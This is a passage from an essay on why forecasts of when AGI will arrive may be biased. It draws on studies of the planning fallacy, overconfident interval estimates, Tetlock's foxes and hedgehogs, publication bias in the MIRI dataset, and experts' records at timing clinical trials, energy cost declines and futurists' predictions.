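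Buehler and colleagues then asked other students, the observers, to predict when these planners would finish. The planners had expected to take 5.5 days but took 6.8, so their predictions were 1.3 days too early. The observers expected 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too late. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the planner's past record, compared with 2.4% of the planners.

A researcher predicting when their own laboratory will build AGI is in the planners' position, while an outside commentator is closer to the observers'. The planning fallacy is therefore a reason to move a developer's date later, but not a commentator's. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, advises planners to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and to believe the answer even if it sounds hideously long. But the observers' predictions were too late, which suggests that planners who follow this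 advice may overestimate how long their project will take.

The outside view also requires a set of similar projects. Forecasters could compare AGI with large software projects, earlier attempts at human-level AI, or inventions such as electric power, and each comparison would suggest a different date. The theses took 1.6 times as long as predicted, but that ratio can't be used to correct AGI forecasts, because the students were weeks from completing something that many others had completed before. The bias can even reverse, since people often overestimate how long short tasks will take, according to research reviewed in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008).

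### Stories with several steps

Someone who isn't building AI can still reach an early date by telling a detailed story about how it will arrive. Suppose that in the story AI systems learn to write software without help, then run experiments, then design better AI systems, then work for months unsupervised, and finally do any office job. If the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening on time, the chance that all five happen on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A listener who finds each step likely may not notice that the whole story is unlikely. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

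The time each step takes causes a bigger error. Suppose the steps happen one after another and each has a lognormal duration, meaning the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The duration has a long right tail, because a step can overrun by many years but can't take less than zero time. With a median of 3 years and a log-standard deviation of 0.8, the most likely duration is 3 × e^(−0.64), or 1.6 years, and the mean is 3 × e^(0.32), or 4.1 years.

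| Measure of duration | One step | Five steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1.6 years | 8 years |
| Median | 3.0 years | 15 years |
| Mean | 4.1 years | 21 years |

Only the means can be added to get the right total, so the five steps take about 21 years on average. The median of the total is about 19 years, and the chance of finishing within 8 years is only about 1%. A forecaster who imagines each step taking its most likely time would predict 8 years, about 11 years less than the median their own beliefs imply. They could make this mistake even if they didn't want AI and had no part in building it.

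Buehler's students seem to have thought about their assignment in much this way, since only 9.8% of them mentioned anything that might go wrong. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, describes a test of how experts judge detailed scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then divided those outcomes into scenarios that combined election results, referendum results and economic downturns. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, so the extra detail had led them to give the scenarios a higher total probability than is possible.

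Tetlock's experts considered scenarios on both sides of the question. Someone who imagines in detail only how AGI could come soon would probably inflate only their probabilities for early dates. But imagining a range of scenarios doesn't reliably fix this. After the experts adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1 again, some of the best forecasters were less accurate than before the exercise.

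Multiplying the probabilities of the steps on one route also understates the chance of success when other routes lead to the same goal. With three independent routes, each with a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. If all three are sure to work eventually and each has a median of 19 years, the median for the fastest is about 14 years. A critic who rejects an early date because one route is improbable must therefore show that AGI depends on that route.

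### Narrow ranges and one big idea

Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overrating your own performance, overrating yourself relative to others, and overprecision, which is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. They report that the first two can reverse, with people underrating their performance on easy tasks and placing themselves too low relative to others on hard ones. Overprecision is more persistent. When researchers ask people questions such as how long the Nile is, and request ranges they are 90% sure contain the answer, fewer than half of the ranges do.

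In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people to give ranges for facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They found that the ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. A forecaster this overconfident who gives an 80% range of 2033 to 2037 might need a ten-year range, such as 2030 to 2040. The 40% figure is an extreme case, and dating a balloon flight is different from predicting an invention because somebody already knows the answer.

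The size of the error also depends on how researchers ask the question. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern describes an experiment in which people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 80% sure contained the truth. The ranges contained it 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits separately. Asking for separate limits helped a lot, but the ranges were still too narrow.

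McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that expertise made little difference to overconfidence. They asked information technology professionals and students to answer questions about the technology industry and the students' university with ranges. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often as the non-experts' ranges did. An AI researcher may similarly have a more accurate median forecast than a member of the public but be no better calibrated.

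People seem to know that they are missing information, but Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people don't know how to widen their distributions to allow for it. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer, then estimated that only about half of the ranges would contain it. A listener could therefore ask a forecaster for a range of AGI dates and then ask separately how likely AGI is to arrive within that range.

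Correcting overprecision can also push a near date later. Someone who says in 2026 that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2029 has almost no room to widen the range towards the present, so most of the extra probability must go to later years, which moves the median later too. A sceptic who is sure that AGI will arrive between 2085 and 2095 can widen the range in both directions.

Tetlock's main study followed experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. He asked the experts to divide probability among three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying the same. Style of thinking best distinguished the accurate forecasters from the rest. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories "foxes".

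*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of these results, reports the groups' scores on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero. Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, which is worse than the −0.01 for random guessing. Statistical models that extrapolated from past data scored 0.07. The best foxes explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, but comparing one group's best with the other's worst exaggerates the gap between the groups.

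Hedgehogs were also slow to change their minds. According to Collins, when an outcome surprised them, they revised their beliefs 19% as much as probability theory required, while foxes revised theirs 59% as much. Suppose that a missed deadline should reduce a forecaster's confidence in a theory from 90% to 40%. At those rates, a fox's confidence would fall to about 60% and a hedgehog's to about 80%. A hedgehog who expected AGI by 2027 might therefore still hold nearly the same theory at the start of 2028 and predict a slightly later date.

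Hedgehogs were less accurate in their own fields than outside them. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock said that such experts use what they know selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions. A 2007 Long Now Foundation summary of one of his talks adds that hedgehogs did worse than foxes, especially on long-term forecasts, which is a bad sign for anyone who predicts a date for AGI from a single theory.

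But this finding is about averages, and a forecaster whose one big idea is correct can beat every fox. Tetlock's questions were about elections and economic growth, which may depend less on a single trend than AI does. If growth in computing power determines when AGI arrives, a hedgehog who has studied little else could be the best person to ask, but it is hard to know beforehand which hedgehog has the right idea.

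### Confident sceptics

Strong views can also lead to late dates. Many people with strong views against AI say "never" or "not for decades" as confidently as others predict AGI within two years. The same processes can explain both kinds of prediction.

Someone whose profession would suffer from AI may want it to come late. Dread can have the same effect, if Engelmann's results apply. The observers in Buehler's experiment predicted completion times that were too late. A sceptic can also tell a detailed story in which AI must overcome ten obstacles, with an 80% chance of overcoming each. If the obstacles are independent, AI has only an 11% chance of overcoming them all, and the sceptic can make that chance as small as they like by adding more. A flat "never" is also more overprecise than almost any range of dates, because it assigns no probability to any year.

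Tetlock's hedgehogs erred in different directions as well. They had a wide range of ideologies, and Collins reports that the average of their forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. Averaging could help that much only because many of their errors cancelled out, which would not have happened if commitment to one big idea had pushed them all the same way.

A strong view is therefore a better sign of a narrow range than of an early date. How early the date is depends mostly on what the person believes and wants. The exceptions are the planning fallacy, which usually makes people expect their own long projects to finish too soon, and the habit of adding up the most likely duration of each step. A sceptic who does this will name a date earlier than their own beliefs imply, even if it is still decades away.

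### When the date comes first

Expecting an early date could also cause a strong view. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI will arrive in ten years has good reason to care about it intensely and perhaps to change careers. Krizan and Windschitl raise the same problem about elections, where expecting a candidate to win may lead people to support that candidate. They note that following people over time could help show whether the expectation or the preference came first, but that few researchers have done it.

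Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 graduates expect AGI by 2035, and that 20% of them take jobs in AI, compared with 2% of the other 900. The AI workforce then includes 20 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 18 who don't. More than half of the workforce expects it by then, compared with 10% of all the graduates, even though working in AI hasn't changed anyone's forecast. This is a selection effect, and it could account for some or all of the 18-year gap between the dates given by AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI dataset.

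The experiments on wishes avoid this problem because the experimenters decided what each participant would want. Nobody can assign careers at random, but researchers could ask students when they expect AGI before they choose a job and again several years later. If working in AI makes people predict earlier dates, students who enter the field should move towards earlier dates more than similar students who choose other work. If expecting AGI soon leads people to work in AI, those who enter the field should already have predicted earlier dates as students. Both effects could occur in the same person, who might join a laboratory because AGI seems close and then, as one of its planners, come to think it even closer.

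## Why the public hears the earliest dates

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to publish a forecast than people who expect it in 2090. Published dates can therefore be too early even if every forecaster is honest and thinks clearly.

### A filter on who speaks

Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI within 20 years, and the natural logarithms of all the researchers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of researchers then expect AGI between 9 and 45 years from now. Suppose also that each researcher's chance of speaking in public is inversely proportional to the number of years they expect to wait. Someone who expects AGI in 5 years is then eight times as likely to speak as someone who expects it in 40.

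With x = ln T, μ = ln 20 and σ = 0.8, the private answers have a density proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). The filter multiplies this by 1/T = e^(−x), and completing the square gives a density proportional to exp(−(x − (μ − σ²))²/2σ²). The public answers therefore follow a bell curve of the same width, with its centre lower by σ² = 0.64. The public hears a median of 20 × e^(−0.64), or about 10.5 years.

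In this example, 19% of the researchers expect AGI within ten years, compared with 47% of those who speak publicly. Another 19% of the researchers expect it to take more than 40 years, compared with 5% of those who speak publicly. The size of the shift depends on how much the researchers disagree and how strongly the filter favours early dates.

| Chance of speaking | Public median if σ = 0.4 | Public median if σ = 0.8 |
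|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 20 years | 20 years |
| Proportional to 1/√T | 18.5 years | 14.5 years |
| Proportional to 1/T | 17 years | 10.5 years |
| Proportional to 1/T² | 14.5 years | 5.6 years |

A journalist who quotes only the most striking answer widens the gap further. If 67 people held these private beliefs, the earliest date among them would typically be about three years away. None of this is evidence against any one speaker's date, but it distorts the impression listeners get from the speakers as a group.

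AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect early predictions to be published more often than late ones. AI in ten years worries people more than AI in a hundred, so they write about it more, and publishers probably prefer the more worrying books. People who collect predictions can add to this bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the MIRI dataset includes a prediction from Kurzweil but none from Kapor.

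Even people who carefully compile AI forecasts can miss late dates. Suppose that ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The ten dates centre on 2050, but the five that a compiler can find centre on about 2025.

People also like to state opinions that they think others don't share, which may be why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". This encourages people who predict very late dates to speak, as well as those who predict very early ones, so it could leave the median unchanged.

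### Polls and publications

Darrach (1970), writing in *Life* magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky said this in conversation, so the wording depends on Darrach's account. A 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, quotes a conditional guess the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, or about 13 to 30 years.

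Predictions like these gave early AI researchers a reputation for wild optimism, but a poll from the same period was much less optimistic. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported how long 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field thought it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the figures behind Michie's graph as 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

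The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. That was still too early by most definitions of human-level AI, but over forty years later than the end of Minsky's range. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents to the poll and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI dataset. When Armstrong and Sotala analysed the original database, they reduced each survey to its median answer, so a poll of dozens of scientists had the same weight as a single magazine quotation.

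The poll seems to have given respondents only five options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have picked 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method, and it isn't clear that he ran the poll himself.

A later poll gave a similar result. In 2006, participants at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, only 9 of the 123 voters said within 25 years, while 50 said more than 50 years and another 50 said never. The median answer was therefore later than 2056, compared with 2042 for the public predictions made since 2000 in the MIRI dataset. The demanding standard of "every aspect" may account for some of the difference.

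Surveys should be less affected by the selection for early dates, because answering is quick and usually anonymous, and people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the question. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that the survey dates were between zero and twenty years later, though the comparison was rough and left most other differences uncontrolled. It estimates that publication biases make the median public date less than ten years too early.

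### Which groups make the predictions

People who work on AGI also make more than their share of the predictions. Müller and Bostrom describe the researchers who pursue general AI directly as a small minority, but according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people working on AGI made 13 of the MIRI dataset's 41 statements since 2000. Other AI researchers made 16, futurists made 6, and everyone else made 6.

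The table below combines median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* with percentages that Armstrong calculated in 2016.

| Group | Median date, since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

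The samples are tiny. Armstrong's percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those are the group sizes, the 13% for "others" is one prediction, and chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 54% and 27% about one time in nine even if AGI researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to name dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

If the gap is real, it could come from optimists choosing to work on AGI. AI Impacts argues that most of the resulting error would be in the AGI researchers' dates, because they are the smaller group. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, and that AGI researchers give dates 20 years earlier than the rest. The average across all researchers is then 2 years earlier than the majority's date but 18 years later than the AGI researchers' date.

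This argument depends on AGI researchers differing from their colleagues only in optimism. If they also know more about AGI, their dates may be more accurate than the average forecast, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as a reason for their earlier dates. Expertise would not directly explain why the futurists' median is just as early, since most futurists have no special technical knowledge, but they may have taken their dates from AGI researchers.

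The groups also differ in surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year there would be a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median was 2040 for people who had attended AGI conferences and 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, many of whom were critical of claims about easy progress. It was 2050 for members of a Greek AI association and for highly cited AI authors. The gap between AGI specialists and technical researchers was about ten years, compared with 18 in the public statements. AGI conference attendees were also the most likely to reply.

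### Always twenty years away

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala seemed to confirm this in 2012. They found that 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting AI dates.

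Researchers may have a motive to predict a date about twenty years away. It is close enough to make their work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers.

Grace showed in 2016 that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misreading of the "expert authority" column. Armstrong and Sotala had counted the 62 predictions with that label as coming from experts and the other 33 as coming from non-experts.

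The mistake put Kurzweil, Brooks, Moravec and Good in both the expert and non-expert groups, because they had justified their dates on some occasions and not on others. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both do research on AGI, counted as non-experts. Repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they can't fully explain why the two groups looked alike. The larger problem is that the label hardly separated experts from non-experts.

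The correction does not change the cluster itself. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) fall between 16 and 25 years ahead, and that count does not depend on the label. A smooth curve like the one in the speaking example, with a median of 20 years, would put about 24% there. Rounding may explain much of the excess, since someone who expects AI in 17 or 23 years will probably say "twenty". After the correction, Armstrong still found that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

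Failed predictions also still resemble the rest, but this is weak evidence that the newer predictions are wrong. A fifty-year prediction made in 1985 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to be mostly short- and medium-range. The claim that experts and non-experts predict alike is no longer supported, because half of the predictions by "others" were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of those by AGI researchers.

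The career motive has little support either. A 60-year-old who plans to retire at 65 can avoid being proved wrong before retirement by predicting a date five years away, while a 30-year-old needs one 35 years away. If this motive shaped predictions, older people would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait in the MIRI dataset is close to zero. Researchers have also not always said "twenty years", since the median in Michie's poll was fifty.

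### Who gains from which date

Predicting an early date can help a laboratory's founder attract money and staff. But people who expect AGI soon are also the most likely to found a laboratory to build it, so an early date alone isn't evidence of salesmanship. In a book that Open Philanthropy cites, Moravec claimed that the computer scientist John McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

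In 1973, McCarthy wrote a memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, to explain how he saw the field "independent of the problem of support". He warned that government funding policy would end in disappointment if it ignored the state of the science. He evidently knew that seeking funding could bias an account of the science, but this doesn't prove that it influenced his goal in 1963.

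Staff at AI laboratories may share their employer's interest in a near date, but some keep forecasting early dates after they leave. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when *AI 2027* appeared, and his median forecast for AGI at the time was 2028.

Academics sometimes have reasons to make AI sound distant. In 1972, ten researchers and industry figures, including McCarthy and Michie, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. They predicted risks but said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their own research. Powell (2023), in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, argues that this claim was disingenuous, and that the researchers' political views and threats to their funding were part of the motive. However, postponing a debate about AI's effects is different from giving a late date for AI.

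Safety advocates can use a near date to make their warnings urgent, but they don't always give the earliest dates. Greenblatt, a safety researcher, gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true.

Sceptics can win attention with a bold claim too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. But someone who argues that AI is impossible gives no date, so a list of predicted dates leaves them out. Such a list would have left out 41% of the voters at the 2006 conference.

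Anyone trying to collect a balanced set of dates has the same difficulty. In a comment on *Timelines to transformative AI*, an investigation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, its compiler says they started with a list of well-known people and looked for their recent predictions, but many had made none. The compiler suspected that the predictions they did find were heavily skewed towards short timelines, so they looked for the views of the economist Robin Hanson.

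### What insiders know and what they keep quiet

People inside AI companies can use new systems before the public sees them, so their early dates may rest on evidence that outsiders lack. This defence is reasonable, but it can explain only a limited gap. If staff see each system a year before its release, outsiders will have the same evidence a year later, and their dates should then be close to the dates insiders gave a year before. If insiders' dates stay ten years earlier than everyone else's year after year, early access is unlikely to be the main reason. Comparing company leaders' past forecasts with what happened is another way to test this defence.

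Insiders may also keep their early dates to themselves. If the chance of speaking in the first example were proportional to T instead of 1/T, the public would hear a median of 38 years, even though the private median would still be 20.

A survey about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, provides some evidence of this kind of silence. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people how likely such systems were to exist by 2040. They also asked each person to guess the median answer of the other experts in their group, and paid participants partly based on the accuracy of these guesses.

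| Group | Participants | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

AI research and policy experts thought their colleagues were much more doubtful than they actually were, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may stop people from saying they expect digital minds soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. The forecasters made the opposite mistake and guessed twice their group's actual median, but there were only seven of them.

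The survey may also have attracted people who expect digital minds soon. The AI experts could then have been right about their colleagues in general and wrong only about the ones who took part. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ran from 15% to 50%, so many participants may have had the same idea of what experts in general believe and applied it to their own group. Researchers may also find it more embarrassing to predict conscious machines than AGI, so they could be quiet about the first and still talk freely about the second.

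## How well experts have timed technologies other than AI

Insiders may give early dates for AI because they know more than outsiders, but nobody can check yet whether that knowledge makes their dates more accurate. Researchers can check forecasts for many other technologies, because the predicted dates have already passed.

### What experts need in order to be good

Weather forecasters and bridge players are well calibrated, according to research cited in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, an evaluation of the forecasts in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. The psychologist James Shanteau asked in 1992 why experts do well in some occupations and badly in others, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein returned to the question in 2009. The three conditions that matter most are that the expert repeats the same kind of task many times, finds out quickly whether each judgement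 was right, and works in a setting regular enough to be predictable.

People who forecast technology decades ahead get few chances to learn from their errors. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day makes about 3,650 forecasts in ten years and can check each one a day later. If it rains on only half of the days given an 80% chance, the forecaster will notice within months. Someone who starts forecasting technologies at 30 and looks 20 years ahead gets the first results at 50 and has time for perhaps one more round. Making a hundred forecasts at once doesn't solve this, because the forecaster can't use the result of one to improve the next. Technology also repeats itself less than weather does, because each technology arrives only once, under laws, prices and research budgets that may never recur.

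Armstrong and Sotala concluded that predicting dates for AI is not a task suited to experts. The same reasoning applies to most long-range technology forecasts, but less strongly where people measure progress every year. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gave chip engineers a regular trend and frequent feedback. Armstrong and Sotala call it a highly successful "non-causal" model, meaning it extrapolates a trend without explaining it.

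Engineers also knew when smaller transistors would stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Dan Luu, an engineer who has graded the old predictions of famous futurists, recalls that by about 2000 even undergraduate courses taught that this would happen soon. Many futurists went on predicting that everything good about computers would double every 18 months. Luu thinks a few minutes with an expert would have shown them how uncertain this was.

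Having something to lose may also improve forecasts. The *Technology Review* evaluation mentions a study of intelligence analysts whose forecasts explained 76% of the variance in geopolitical outcomes, much better than earlier research had found, supposedly because the analysts were more accountable. Companies are accountable to investors, who punish them for choosing the wrong technology. But forecasters with a lot to lose can still be wrong. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft had excellent information and a great deal of money at stake when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

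### Trials that finish late

Clinical trials test experts' timing under fairly favorable conditions, since the scientist in charge knows the subject well and learns the outcome within a few years. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares these scientists' forecasts with what happened.

| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
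|---|---|---|
| The treatment met its main goal | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| The trial recruited as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| The trial closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators' forecasts of timing were by far the worst. The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.52 on whether their trials would close on time. Forecasting the usual rate of on-time closure for every trial would have scored 0.14.

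They did know something about the science. When one trial met its main goal and another didn't, they had given the successful trial the higher probability about 77% of the time. But their probabilities were too high overall, so their Brier score for the main goal was also 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would score. Experts can evidently be good at telling which projects will work even if they are bad at predicting when those projects will finish.

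These scientists were forecasting their own projects, so the planning fallacy is an obvious explanation. An expert who watches a whole industry has less reason to make the same mistake.

### Energy costs that fell too fast

Forecasts of energy costs are the strongest evidence that experts don't always expect technology too soon. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts with simple statistical models on six energy technologies for which they had both expert forecasts and actual costs. They started each model at various years in the past and had it forecast the cost in 2019.

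Some of the models used Wright's law, in which every doubling of total production cuts cost by the same percentage. Cost is proportional to X^(−b), where X is total production to date, so if b = 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper. Other models used a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year however much people produce.

Both the experts and the models expected too little progress. Their median forecasts of 2019 costs were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre linked to one of the study's authors. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were for five of the six. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also contained the actual cost much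 more often than the experts' ranges did.

An expert who underestimates how fast a technology's cost will fall is in effect predicting too late a date. Suppose a battery costs $100 and drivers will buy electric cars once it costs $50. An expert who thinks the price will fall by 8% a year expects this to take a little over eight years. If the price actually falls by 15% a year, it takes a little over four, and the expert's signed error is about +4 years.

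Between 2015 and 2020, wind power costs fell far faster than experts had predicted. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reported the views of 163 experts surveyed in 2015. In their median scenario, costs would fall by 35% to 41% by 2050, and they saw a 10% chance of a fall of more than 50%. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the forecasts of costs in 2050 were half as high as before.

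The 2020 median forecast for the cost of wind power in 2050 was half the 2015 one, or about 30% to 33% of the original cost. That is a total fall of roughly 67% to 70%, and the experts of 2015 had given only a 10% chance to any fall above 50%. The comparison is rough because the surveys combined several kinds of wind power, and nobody knows the cost in 2050 yet. But a group whose ranges were wide enough would rarely need to move its median that far in five years.

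The experts of 2020 may also have made their ranges too narrow. According to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, they saw only a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than a further 54% to 64% by 2050.

Fear of ridicule may partly explain why the experts were so cautious. Gambhir, an energy researcher interviewed by Quartz, thinks that anyone who forecasts an 80% fall in cost within ten years risks being laughed at, although solar power has achieved that. If he is right, energy experts avoid making the boldest forecasts for fear of embarrassment, whereas AI forecasters gain publicity from theirs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the statistical models' forecasts were also too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, making past trends a poor guide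 to its future.

The six technologies are also closely related, and the forecasts covered at most ten years. The same subsidies could have made all of them cheaper than expected, so the five misses may not be independent. The authors warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. Still, *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies in which many projections remained too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

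New technologies are hard to model because there is little past production to extrapolate from. Forecasts also depend on the choice of model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible versions of the learning curve gave very different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. For example, modelers have to decide whether experience in one country also makes the machines cheaper in another.

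Experts can help here if they are asked questions they can answer. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much builders must adapt it to each customer, then used the answers to choose a range of learning rates from technologies with a known history. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The result is encouraging, but testing the method on technologies with known costs is easier than making a real forecast, since anyone rating solar panels today knows that they became cheap.

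### Two ways to grade a futurist

Futurists' predictions range from phones to space colonies, and their records are harder to grade than a list of costs. Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work, so he took futurists from Wikipedia's list instead of picking ones he remembered as successful. He graded predictions as written, so a near miss counted as a miss. He left out statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could make them false.

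Few of the predictions were right. Patrick Dixon did best among the futurists whose predictions were specific enough to score, getting 8 out of 79 right (10%) in the part of his 1998 book *Futurewise* that Luu graded in full. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, or 6% if one half-right prediction is counted as right.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, judged a different group much less harshly in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right about the future. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, searched it for predictions and hired people to help grade them. Karnofsky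 then looked at the predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

His percentages leave out every prediction that Arb marked as ambiguous or a near miss. The last column of this table shows the percentages if all those predictions count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if all unclear cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
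| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Luu would drop the ambiguous cases and count only the near misses as wrong, which would give a combined figure between 37% and 44%. Near misses therefore explain very little of the gap between 44% and Dixon's 10%. They matter more in small groups of predictions. Karnofsky counts 11 of Asimov's predictions purely about what technology could do as right and 4 as wrong, a hit rate of 73%. The rate falls to 48% if the 8 unclear cases also count as wrong.

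Luu's other complaint is that Arb gave credit for statements too vague to be proved wrong. For example, Arb marked a passage that only asks questions about the effect of computers on professional sport as "unambiguously right". The objection is fair, and it is hard to know how many of the 171 hits are too vague to count. But even with all 69 unclear cases counted as wrong, the rate would fall to 10% only if Luu discarded more than four-fifths of the hits and kept every miss. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who made the predictions and what kinds of prediction they made. After counting near misses as wrong, Luu still accepts that the three writers would score well above his futurists.

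When the same person grades the same predictions under two rules, any difference in score comes from the rules. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge published nine predictions about computing. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for what he wrote, but 7 or 8 out of 9 (78% or 89%) for getting the general direction right.

Luu and Karnofsky also want the grades for different purposes. Karnofsky was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, and wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the world 30 or 50 years ahead. A prediction that comes true ten years late still has some value for this purpose. Luu accuses him of repeatedly interpreting the evidence too generously in favour of his conclusion. Luu's rule is better for someone deciding whether to believe a particular prediction in a book.

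Neither set of grades provides much evidence about timing. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date. Of those, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were unclear. Luu took deadlines into account, but graded a prediction as wrong whether the technology arrived a year late or never arrived.

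### Why the hit rates don't average

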